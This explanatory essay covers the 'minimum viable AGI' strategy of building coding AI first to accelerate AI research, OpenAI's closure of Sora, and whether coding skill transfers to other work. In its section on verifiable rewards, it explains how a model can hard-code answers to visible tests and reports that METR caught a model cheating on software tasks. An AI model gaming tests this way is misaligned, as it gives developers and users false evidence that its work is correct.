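# Minimum Viable AGI: The Strategy of Building AI That Codes Before Other Products

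## What "minimum viable AGI" means and what the argument claims

Minimum viable AGI is the least general AI system that would still bring the gains people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. Some people at AI companies think this would be a system that writes software well enough to speed up AI research. They conclude that a laboratory should build it first and leave most other products for later.

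The conclusion matters because a laboratory has a limited number of chips and researchers at any given time. It must choose whether to use them to train a model that codes or, for example, a video generator, which turns a written description into a short film. People in the field call the processing power needed for this training compute, and chips, money and electricity all limit it. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a social video app called Sora. In a forum post titled *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?*, a user asked why the company was devoting staff, compute and management attention to such products when it could be racing toward more powerful AI. The user guessed that investors might want more revenue or more products, and that a new video model might at least teach OpenAI something. OpenAI has since shut down its video generator, a decision its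 president, Greg Brockman, discussed with Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

### AGI, coding agents and self-improvement

AGI has no agreed definition, and whether it already exists depends on which definition you use. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wikipedia defines it as AI that performs at human level or better on virtually all cognitive tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, quoted both definitions in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026 and argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met neither. It could not, for example, run a vending machine profitably. By September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman thought AGI had probably arrived, and so did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026)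 pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the business interests of the people who offer them, and that the term helps companies attract private and public money while avoiding accountability. Even if they are wrong, "build AGI first" is a poor instruction when nobody can tell whether a company has carried it out. Cotra addresses this problem by defining a milestone by its consequences. Her example is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves if every human died, including by operating the necessary power plants and chip factories. Minimum viable AGI is also defined by its consequences, but the threshold is far lower. A system qualifies if it speeds up AI research, whatever else it can or cannot do.

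The coding agent is the candidate for that role. A language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict, and so to write, more text. A coding agent is a language model with tools and instructions for using them. It reads the files of a software project, writes a change, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours with little help.

Much of the work in making a new AI model is programming. Programmers write the code that cleans the training data, spreads the training over thousands of chips and scores the results. A coding agent can therefore work on the model that will replace it. If the replacement is better at this work, it can contribute more to the next model. People call this process recursive self-improvement.

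Coding agents help engineers but are still some distance from developing AI on their own. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes three futures set out by Anthropic. AI might stay below the best human engineers. It might keep speeding up software work while people control research and development, which Anthropic considers most likely. Or it might become able to improve itself. The strategy does not strictly need AI that improves itself, since a laboratory whose engineers work much faster already has an advantage over its rivals.

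### Two uses of the phrase

In *AGI is Here*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2026) argues that "minimum viable AGI" has already arrived. Worley wrote the post about two weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 came out on the same day in February. It uses four criteria, roughly those Worley would have given in 2018. The system must be able to think, including in novel ways; plan; achieve goals, some of which it sets itself; and be flexible enough to make a real attempt at most human tasks. Worley finds it hard to deny that the new models meet the first three. Flexibility is debatable because a chatbot cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but Worley blames the equipment around the model for that. The models lack much of what people usually associate with AGI, such as continual learning or a robot body, but Worley considers them "just general enough that we should meaningfully begin applying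 the AGI label".

Several readers disagreed. One argued that "general" allows no exceptions, so a system that does some things well and fails at others is only a good narrow AI. Another had seen an earlier model plan well in programming but get confused by anything unfamiliar, and would have bet against Opus 4.6 outside code and mathematics. A third preferred to replace the label with separate thresholds. One threshold was whether a leading laboratory could employ the AI in place of a junior researcher, and this reader thought no model had reached it.

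That last threshold is close to the strategic use of the phrase, which refers to the capability that would make the rest come sooner. Eric Steinberger, the head of the coding start-up Magic, may have been the first to state this idea clearly, in *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, a 10 September 2024 episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast Training Data. The host asked whether Magic had picked software engineering because it is the lever for automating everything else. Steinberger called it "the minimum viable AGI, because then it creates everything else", and added that Magic would not train something like Sora. He thought Sora was a fantastic video generator, but of no interest on the way to AGI for anyone who believed that models would soon code themselves.

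Steinberger reasoned that Magic's staff build AI models mostly by doing software engineering, so a model that was a great software engineer could do everyone's job at the company. Magic could then run many copies of it, and the number of good researchers in the world would no longer limit its progress. He wanted the copies to improve the models and to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

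The phrase "minimum viable AGI" plays on "minimum viable product," a start-up term that Eric Ries popularized in his 2011 book *The Lean Startup*. Ries meant the version of a product that lets a company learn the most about its customers with the least effort, such as a bare website put up to find out whether anyone wants to order from it. Minimum viable AGI keeps the idea of doing no more than necessary at first, but for a different reason. The website gives its owners information and leaves them to build the next version themselves, while minimum viable AGI is supposed to do a good part of that building.

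Steinberger's "minimum" is also a high bar. When the host mentioned agents that solved 14 percent of SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software faults, Steinberger doubted that even 96 percent would be enough. He wanted code so reliable that nobody had to review it, which he put at somewhere above 99 percent. Worley wants a system that can do many kinds of tasks and is fairly relaxed about how well it does each one, while Steinberger needs only coding but wants it to be near-perfect. A model could easily meet one standard without meeting the other.

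### Older versions and other names

The idea that a machine could build its own successor is much older than coding agents. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

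Good's machine surpasses people at everything, but his argument relies only on its ability to design machines. A machine with only that ability would be close to Steinberger's minimum. By 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, had described a system closer to this minimum than Good's. He called it "seed AI", an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A seed AI can start well below human level in most respects, as long as it can work on itself.

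Yudkowsky was thinking of a program that rewrites its own source code. The strategy has to work differently with today's language models, because their skill sits in billions of numbers set by training. Nobody, including the model, can edit those numbers the way a programmer edits a program. A coding agent has to improve its successor indirectly, by changing the training software, preparing data and running trial experiments. Every round of improvement uses compute, and somebody has to pay for a new training run at the end of it.

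Few companies that follow the strategy call it minimum viable AGI. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, wrote in a memo to the company's AI staff that "Code matters most" because AGI would come "when the AI improves itself", probably with a lot of human help at first. The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* printed the memo in full in early 2025. Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the start-up first build a superintelligent coding system, then use it as the blueprint for all other work on computers. Bronsdon (2025) interviewed the founders of Poolside, whose approach is summed up by the interview's title, *First Code, Then AGI*. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, described Recursive, a company that wants to build self-improving superintelligence and has begun with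 a coding model. OpenAI speaks of an automated AI researcher. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) still gives superhuman coding agents and automated AI research as the company's goal.

These companies don't all expect to reach general AI in the same way. Reflection AI expects the methods that produce a great AI programmer to also produce a great AI office worker. Steinberger expects the AI programmer to build systems that are good at other tasks, so it need not be good at those tasks itself. Either view could be right even if the other is wrong.

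### The argument in five claims

Supporters seldom spell out every step. Put together from what they say, the argument runs:

1. Compute and researchers are so scarce that a laboratory cannot pursue coding and its other large projects at full strength together.
2. Skill at coding spreads to other skills.
3. An AI that codes well can do enough AI research to speed it up.
4. The speed-up compounds: faster research gives better models, and better models make research faster again.
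5. The laboratory can then build its other products later, at lower cost.

Any of the five claims can fail while the others hold, so the whole argument is weaker than it feels. If each claim had, for illustration, an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third. Some failures would be worse than others. If the speed-up never compounds, the laboratory can still do research faster. If coding agents prove useless for research, it still has a coding product to sell, which Magic always meant to do.

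Scarcity is the easiest of the five to believe. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The shortage is worse for smaller companies. Magic, which does not have 100,000 chips, has had to find ways to use less compute. It reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the training computation. But scarcity forces a choice only if the rival product contributes nothing to the main goal. CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* argues that the likes, views and comments on a video app are rich training data for a company that wants to simulate the world. On that view, some of OpenAI's spending on Sora went toward AGI.

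Whether coding skill will transfer to other tasks is harder to judge in advance. Brockman now thinks the technology under OpenAI's coding agent is "mostly not about code at all" and mostly about solving problems. Reflection AI likewise expects the breakthroughs to "extend naturally" to other computer work. But code is unusually good training material because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. No such check exists for a business plan or a poem, so a model might learn habits that help only on tasks that can be checked this way.

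Coding skill also may not transfer to the other parts of AI research, such as deciding which ideas to test and whether a good result is real. If it doesn't, an agent can take over the programming, but people will still have to do the rest. Experiments also require chips and days of running time, however quickly an agent writes the code.

Compounding requires more than a single speed-up. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to produce a new generation of models, and a coding agent cuts this to nine. If nothing else changes, every later generation also takes nine months, and the laboratory stays a third faster than before. This is useful but not an explosion, because Good's argument requires each generation to shorten the wait again. If each wait were a quarter shorter than the last, the waits would be twelve months, nine, just under seven, about five, and so on, and the whole infinite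 series would add up to four years. No real laboratory could keep this up forever, so the cuts must shrink at some point, and the dispute is over how soon that would happen.

The claim that other products will come later and cheaper gets the least attention, but it may be less safe than it looks. Better models would save a laboratory engineering work, but they would not supply the chips for training a video model or win back customers who had gone to a competitor in the meantime. The claim is also in tension with compounding. If research keeps getting faster, each chip becomes more valuable to the research, and the laboratory has less reason every year to spare any for video. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the pain of deciding how to allocate compute inside OpenAI "goes up, not down, over time".

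## Why OpenAI gave up its video generator and turned to code

In March 2026, OpenAI decided to close Sora, the video app it had launched six months earlier, and use the chips for coding and business products instead. This is the clearest real case of a laboratory choosing code over video. But the people who made the decision gave several reasons, and only some of them have to do with AI that improves AI.

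### Six months of Sora

Sora started as a research project. Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that could simulate the physical world, which they tried to do by generating video from text. OpenAI previewed the first model in February 2024 and released it to the public that December. The team worked apart from the researchers who build ChatGPT's language models and was so secretive that some former employees described it as a startup within a startup, as Jin and Toonkel reported in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article.

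The app followed at the end of September 2025. Users typed a description and, a few minutes later, got a ten-second clip that could include their own face. The clips went into a feed like TikTok's. OpenAI wanted some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that such feeds attract, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). Although people needed an invitation, the app topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

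Interest in Sora soon faded. Downloads rose from 2.5 million in October to 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to the Appfigures data in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. Downloads fell in December even though it is usually a good month for apps, because people get new phones. Daily users peaked at about a million soon after the launch and later dropped below half a million. Monthly users, who include people who open the app only occasionally, numbered 4.7 million in March, compared with 7.8 million for Kling, a Chinese rival, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026).

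These users paid very little. Spending inside the app peaked at $540,000 in December and fell to $367,000 in January, according to Dataconomy, and ForkLog put the total by late January at $1.4 million. Most of Sora's revenue came through ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 or $200 a month, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Those subscribers were also paying for ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much of their money was for Sora.

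At the start of 2026 OpenAI still seemed committed to Sora. Disney had agreed in December to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In early February Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said on a podcast that the company was "excited about what we're seeing" with Sora. The Sora team was about to train a new model that would make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled the training after working out what it would cost. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would shut down the app and the developer version, and it dropped the plan to put video in ChatGPT. It had updated Sora's content policies a day earlier, according to Heath's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026). The Disney deal collapsed before any money changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI set 26 April as the last day for the app and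 24 September for the developer version.

### One million dollars a day, or fifteen

Press reports put the cost of Sora at either $15 million or $1 million a day. The larger figure is a two-part estimate that Forbes published in November 2025. The first part is the cost of a clip. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed that a ten-second video takes about 40 minutes of time on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models. Renting a GPU costs just under $2 an hour, so a clip costs about $1.30. Windows Central reported that OpenAI was charging developers $1 for such a clip, so this part of the estimate is believable.

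The second part of the estimate is the number of clips, about 11 million a day according to TMTPost's *OpenAI's Sora Burns Through $15 Million a Day in Computing Costs* (2025). This figure is little more than a guess. Forbes began with 4.5 million app users, which looks more like a count of downloads than of daily users. If a million people used the app daily, each would have had to make eleven videos a day, and by the time of the closure the app allowed only about five free ones. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* warned that the estimate relied on "several moving targets". Later writers were less careful, and Asplund's *Why Sora failed* (2026) gives the $15 million as fact.

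The smaller figure comes from one unnamed person, who told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day. The running cost was higher than the loss because Sora had some revenue, but how much higher depends on how the source treated ChatGPT subscriptions. It is also unclear which months the figure covers. Still, it fits the number of users, since at $1.30 each, a million dollars pays for about 770,000 clips, or one or two a day for each of half a million people. It is probably the better estimate for Sora's last months, while $15 million looks too high even for the busiest weeks. In either case, OpenAI knew about the problem. Peebles, who led Sora, wrote in October 2025 that its economics were "completely unsustainable".

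A million dollars a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 2 percent of the $20 billion in revenue that OpenAI reported for 2025, according to Calcalist. The company could spare the money more easily than the chips. At the price Mathivanan assumed, a million dollars a day pays for about 21,000 GPUs running around the clock, and OpenAI did not have enough GPUs for its other products. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) summarizes a July interview in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took some of the blame for the shortage. He said the company had "badly undershot" its need for compute because he had let the financial markets scare him.

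### Why OpenAI dropped video and kept images

Video needs so much compute because a clip contains a lot of material and all of it has to fit together. A language model writes a page of text in several hundred small steps, adding a few pieces of words at each step. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures, and a ball that rolls behind a chair in one picture has to look the same when it comes out in a later one. Sora is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and cleans it up over many passes. On each pass, a typical diffusion model for video compares thousands of small patches of the clip with one another, both within and across frames. Doubling the number of patches roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so longer and sharper videos need much more compute. Asplund says that video takes about 100 times as much compute as text, although the ratio depends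 on how long the video and the text are.

Brockman gave a different reason for dropping video when he spoke to Kantrowitz in April. He said the Sora models are on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, the language models used in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A tech tree is the chart in a strategy game that shows which inventions lead to which others. Brockman meant that OpenAI builds the two kinds of model in very different ways, so it has to pay for both and can't count on progress with one to improve the other.

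Some OpenAI researchers had reached a similar view earlier. They could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each team had, and Sora's share surprised them, because video tools made little money and did nothing to improve the language models. This is some evidence that spending on Sora did not also help build AGI, at least if AGI comes from language models. OpenAI kept the Sora researchers, though, and moved them to simulating the physical world for robots. Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence needs a model of the physical world.

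OpenAI kept image generation because it is on the GPT branch. ChatGPT's image generator uses the same architecture as the language models, and Brockman said that speech does too, so when OpenAI improves the shared technology, it can improve all of these products. Fortune (2025) describes both image and video generation as costly ventures that take far more computing power than text. But images were very popular in ChatGPT, and OpenAI was willing to pay for them as long as it did not have to maintain a second kind of model.

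Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on one branch. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes", but said a company in this field has to choose.

### What Simo and Altman said

Simo prepared the staff for the change at a company meeting in mid-March. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she told them, according to Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers*. She wanted the company to "nail productivity", especially for businesses, called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call", and said OpenAI was acting as if it were in a "code red". These quotations come from the Wall Street Journal. Arámburo (2026) noted in Reuters's *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* that OpenAI declined to comment on the Journal's report. CNBC also reported that Simo had talked about pausing "side quests" to focus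 on coding and business users, so there is little reason to doubt the gist.

At the time of that meeting, OpenAI still planned to put video into ChatGPT. About a week later, Altman told employees in a memo that closing Sora would free compute to run the next language model, code-named Spud. According to a press account that Parekh quotes in *AI*, Altman also wrote that the company had finished the first and largest stage of Spud's training. He expected a "very strong model" within a few weeks and said his team believed it could "really accelerate the economy".

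Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Laurie Segall, released on 2 April. He said that OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He compared the decision to one that OpenAI had made years earlier, when it shut down its robotics work and other promising projects to concentrate on GPT-3, an early language model. (The Sora team has now gone to work on robotics.)

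Altman also had a reason that had little to do with chips. He said that putting Sora into ChatGPT would have created "a series of incentives" and that, to win, OpenAI would have had to make decisions it did not want to make, according to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), an announcement of the interview. He presumably meant the pressure to keep people watching, which every company with a video feed faces.

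### Customers, Anthropic and automated research

The executives' statements mix three motives: revenue from business customers, rivalry with Anthropic, and a wish to automate AI research. Any of these would lead a company to prefer code to video, so the timing of the decision and OpenAI's plans for the chips are better evidence of which ones mattered.

The evidence for the business motive is strong. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company gives compute to whatever brings the most long-term economic value. Heath reported that OpenAI wanted the chips for Codex and its business products. Altman also wrote in his memo of running Spud, which suggests serving it to users more than doing research with it. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* pointed out that closing Sora would rid the company of a money-losing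 product and a source of complaints about copyright and faked videos of celebrities.

Rivalry with Anthropic is an equally well-supported explanation, and it is hard to separate from the business motive because Anthropic was winning business customers. Anthropic had concentrated on code earlier. Fortune reported in November 2025 that Anthropic was trying to stay out of image and video generation and got about 80 percent of its revenue from corporate customers. Its coding agent, Claude Code, went on sale in mid-2025 and within six months was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, which rose to $2.5 billion by February 2026. By April, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Anthropic as a whole was bringing in more than $30 billion a year, against about $25 billion for OpenAI. These annual rates are projected from a shorter period's sales, which can make a fast-growing company look bigger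 than it is, but OpenAI was worried that Anthropic had overtaken it.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI fell behind because its models, despite having the best results in programming competitions, had never dealt with a real company's code, which is much messier. OpenAI began serious work on this only in mid-2025, when it assigned a team to build training tasks that resembled real software work, including the interruptions. By the spring Brockman thought the company had caught up, and in July Altman said that Codex had passed Claude Code. Both men had a commercial interest in saying so, but Codex was certainly growing. Simo put its weekly users in March at more than two million, about four times as many as in January.

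Anthropic's reasons for choosing code are harder to establish. Its sales would look the same whether it chose code because businesses would pay for it or mainly because it wanted a tool for its own researchers. In 2026, it set out three futures for self-improving AI, which show that it takes the use of AI in AI research seriously. But it did so after choosing code, so they are weak evidence of why it made that choice.

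OpenAI already wanted to automate AI research before it decided to close Sora. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do the work of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information wrote at the time that this goal was one reason OpenAI focused so heavily on coding. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the planned system would do everything an OpenAI research scientist does and "massively accelerate" the development of new models.

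But OpenAI already had this aim in October 2025, when it was giving Sora a large share of its chips, so the aim alone cannot explain why it changed course in March. By then, Anthropic's sales had grown and Sora's audience had shrunk. Coding agents had also improved. Brockman said that with the models of December 2025, AI went from doing about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent. That made automated research look more realistic, and Altman told Segall that three or six months earlier he had not expected to be at this point. So the research motive may also have grown stronger over the winter. Still, the best evidence that it led OpenAI to close Sora comes from interviews given afterwards, when "automated researchers" was a more attractive explanation than falling behind a competitor. The research motive probably helped OpenAI decide where to concentrate, while customers and Anthropic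 made the decision urgent.

The motives also support one another, because a lab that sells a coding agent can spend the revenue on research. OpenAI says that revenue from growing use "funds the next generation of research and infrastructure".

### Why OpenAI released Sora at all

If OpenAI wanted automated researchers in October 2025, launching a video app at almost the same time was an odd choice. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, Newport found the launch hard to reconcile with the belief that AI would soon run large parts of the economy. The same mismatch puzzled the forum user who asked about Sora and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, in late 2025, and the people who replied offered several theories.

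Most of the theories involved money. One person thought OpenAI was trying to build an app for everything, since it could justify its valuation only by taking over several industries. Another expected Sora to be profitable and doubted that OpenAI could still turn down a profitable product. Others suspected that it wanted to sell advertising, or that it was becoming an ordinary technology company that talked about AGI to please investors and needed a business to fall back on if AGI took decades. Sora was not profitable. The app for everything was a better guess, because OpenAI is now merging ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one program, but it has left video out.

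Someone else pointed out that a browser would produce useful training data, because it could record an AI doing tasks on the web. That argument supported Atlas, the browser OpenAI kept, more than it supported Sora.

OpenAI closed Sora when better language models gave it a more valuable use for the same chips. This contradicted the bleakest theory from months earlier, which held that OpenAI had turned to entertainment because progress had stalled and it had nothing better to do with its chips. According to that theory, bigger training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, and models that reason at length had proved too inefficient. Altman still maintained in July that Sora "would have been super successful", but this can't be tested now that the product is gone.

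None of these theories involved OpenAI's staff. In the spring of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, tried to hire dozens of OpenAI's top researchers, including Peebles. OpenAI gave Peebles a raise, and he was soon in charge of both a new video model and the app. Jin and Toonkel do not claim that Meta's offer led to the app. But good researchers were as scarce as chips, and a company that wants to keep them may have to let them work on the projects they joined for.

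## Does skill at coding spread to other kinds of work?

A laboratory that builds a coding model first is counting on the model to become useful for much more than code. Brockman implied that this has already happened when he told Kantrowitz that the technology is "mostly not about code at all." He could be right in two ways. Practice at coding might make a model better at reasoning in general, which is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Or the model might reason no better than before but still do many other jobs by writing programs to do them, and the evidence for this is fairly good.

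### How a model learns from tests

After a language model learns to predict text, companies train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. When the task is to write code, the score can come from tests that a computer runs in seconds. A score that software can compute reliably is called a verifiable reward. According to Brockman, OpenAI began with mathematics and programming problems because they have a "perfect verifier".

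Suppose the task is to write a program that takes a year and returns the number of days in February. The two tests check that 2023 gives 28 and 2024 gives 29. The model writes eight programs, and the computer gives each one a 1 if it passes both tests and a 0 if it doesn't. Three programs pass, so the average score is 0.375. In one common method, each passing program then counts as 0.625 better than average and each failing one as 0.375 worse. The training software slightly changes the numbers inside the model to make it more likely to write the passing programs and less likely to write the others. It then repeats the process with many thousands of other tasks.

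But the three passing programs may be very different. One contains the full rule for leap years. Another treats every fourth year as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900. The third returns 28 for 2023 and 29 for anything else, which a model might write if it could see the tests. All three get the same score, so training makes all three more likely. Adding a test for 1900 would catch both incorrect programs. But if the model could see that test too, it could add 1900 to the answers it hard-codes.

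METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Even without cheating, bad code can pass weak tests. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The code may fix the fault but be badly written or break something the tests don't cover. So even in programming, a perfect verifier is rarer than Brockman's phrase suggests.

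### Better reasoning or better tools

Practice at coding might improve reasoning because a programmer has to break a problem into steps, keep track of what each step has changed, and find the one that went wrong. A model that learns to do this with programs might do it with contracts or budgets too. A laboratory could test this by training one copy of a model on code and another on something else, with the same amount of compute, and then comparing them on work that involves no code. Comparing released models is a poor test because each new model differs from the last in many ways.

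Reed thinks that if reinforcement learning generalized well, the companies would have shown it by now, after more than a year of investing heavily in it. He notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeatedly pressed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on this point. In Reed's view, Amodei could offer only a weak analogy with early language models, which picked up general skills from predicting text.

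The best model at coding is not always the best at other work, though it usually should be if coding is the main source of general skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. On the software version it scored 164, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they considered it bad at software engineering. These results show that a company can lead in other fields without leading in code. They don't rule out the first route, since all of these models code well by any earlier standard and the gaps between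 them may be too small to matter.

The second route is much easier to observe. The results of most office work are stored in files, which programs can read and change. A coding agent asked to find duplicate invoices in a spreadsheet can write a short program to compare the rows. It doesn't need training on invoices, as long as it interprets the request correctly and can check the result.

People already use coding agents for work other than coding. An OpenAI employee told Kantrowitz about someone who asked Codex for help with a video. Codex built a plugin for the video editor Adobe Premiere, divided the video into chapters and began the edit. Brockman described a colleague in communications who connects Codex to Slack and email to summarize large amounts of feedback. He admitted that Codex was still hard for non-programmers to use because they run into errors that a developer would know how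 to fix.

In Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while people used the agent more to run software, analyze data and write documents that contain no code. By comparing the tasks with freelance job postings, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25 percent. These findings show that users find a coding agent worth using for other work, but they don't show how good that work is. Sessions succeeded more often when the user knew the subject well, so some of the skill still came from the person.

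The second route can even produce video. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model makes animations and educational videos with sound by writing code. Code suits diagrams and cartoons better than lifelike footage, so this would not have replaced Sora. Still, it is a small example of a coding model making something that a laboratory might otherwise have built a separate model for.

### Freelance work

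The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is a better test of whether coding agents can do other people's jobs. It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for a client. Each project has a written brief, the files the freelancer needed and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis.

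An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The index is the percentage of projects that the agent passes, with no partial credit.

Relatively little of this work is programming. The index leaves out back-end development, which is work on the parts of a website that visitors don't see, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. It also leaves out work done in a team and work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, so an agent could score 100 percent and still be a poor employee.

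In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent, or about six projects. Some failures were very basic, such as empty files, an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and pictures of a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues thought many failures came from the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when that required looking or listening. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing, collecting data from websites, and code for interactive charts.

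One early result fits the second route. GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent when it worked by typing commands and 0.8 percent when it worked by looking at the screen and clicking. But the difference is only about two projects, so it could easily be chance.

By the middle of 2026 the best score had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 achieved it running inside Claude Code, and the OpenAI models ran inside Codex. The testers gave these coding agents a way to see and click on the screen, along with more than 30 professional programs for jobs from 3D modelling to sheet music. With these additions, the agents were designing engagement rings and drawing floor plans.

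Better models explain only part of that rise, because the testers had also improved the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent played a demanding client and sent the work back until it approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results. Nobody ran the 2025 models in the new scaffold, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from each change.

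In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. Anthropic's results for four recent models allow a rough comparison with the models' scores on coding and on reading charts, a skill an agent needs when it checks visual work.

| Model | Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | Reading charts (Chartography) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% | 44.8% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 64.4% | 21.3% |
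| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 73.4% | 41.3% |

Models that code better generally do better on freelance work, as one would expect if coding skill spreads to other work. But Fable 5.2 completes twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, even though it is only a few points ahead at coding and at reading charts. Part of the reason may be that a project counts only if all of it is acceptable. If each project had ten parts, an agent that got each part right 85 percent of the time would complete about 20 percent of projects, while one that got each part right 91.5 percent of the time would complete about 41 percent. A small improvement in reliability could therefore account for the whole difference.

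Anthropic may also have trained Fable 5.2 directly on this kind of work. It scored 64.9 percent on a robotics simulation, more than double Fable 5.1's 27.6 percent, and that gain is hard to explain by better coding alone. The index shows that models which code well are quickly becoming good at other things too, but not that their coding skill is the cause.

### Where answers can be checked

Progress has been more impressive in fields where a computer can check the answer. Fable 5.2 and its twin, Mythos 5.2, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during pre-release testing, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. The theorem is that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Mathematicians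 proved it in the 1990s, but only specialists can follow their argument.

Writing formal proofs is a nearly ideal task for a model trained with verifiable rewards. The tests in the February example covered only two years, but a proof checker examines every step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the ones before, so the model can't pass by guessing which steps will be checked. A formal proof is also a kind of program, so the result is better evidence of how far coding skill extends within programming than of whether it spreads to very different kinds of work.

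A model that can formalize one of the most famous proofs in mathematics in 30 hours still fails 59 percent of the projects on an index of freelance work, where the typical project took a person less than twelve hours. METR (2026) likewise judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

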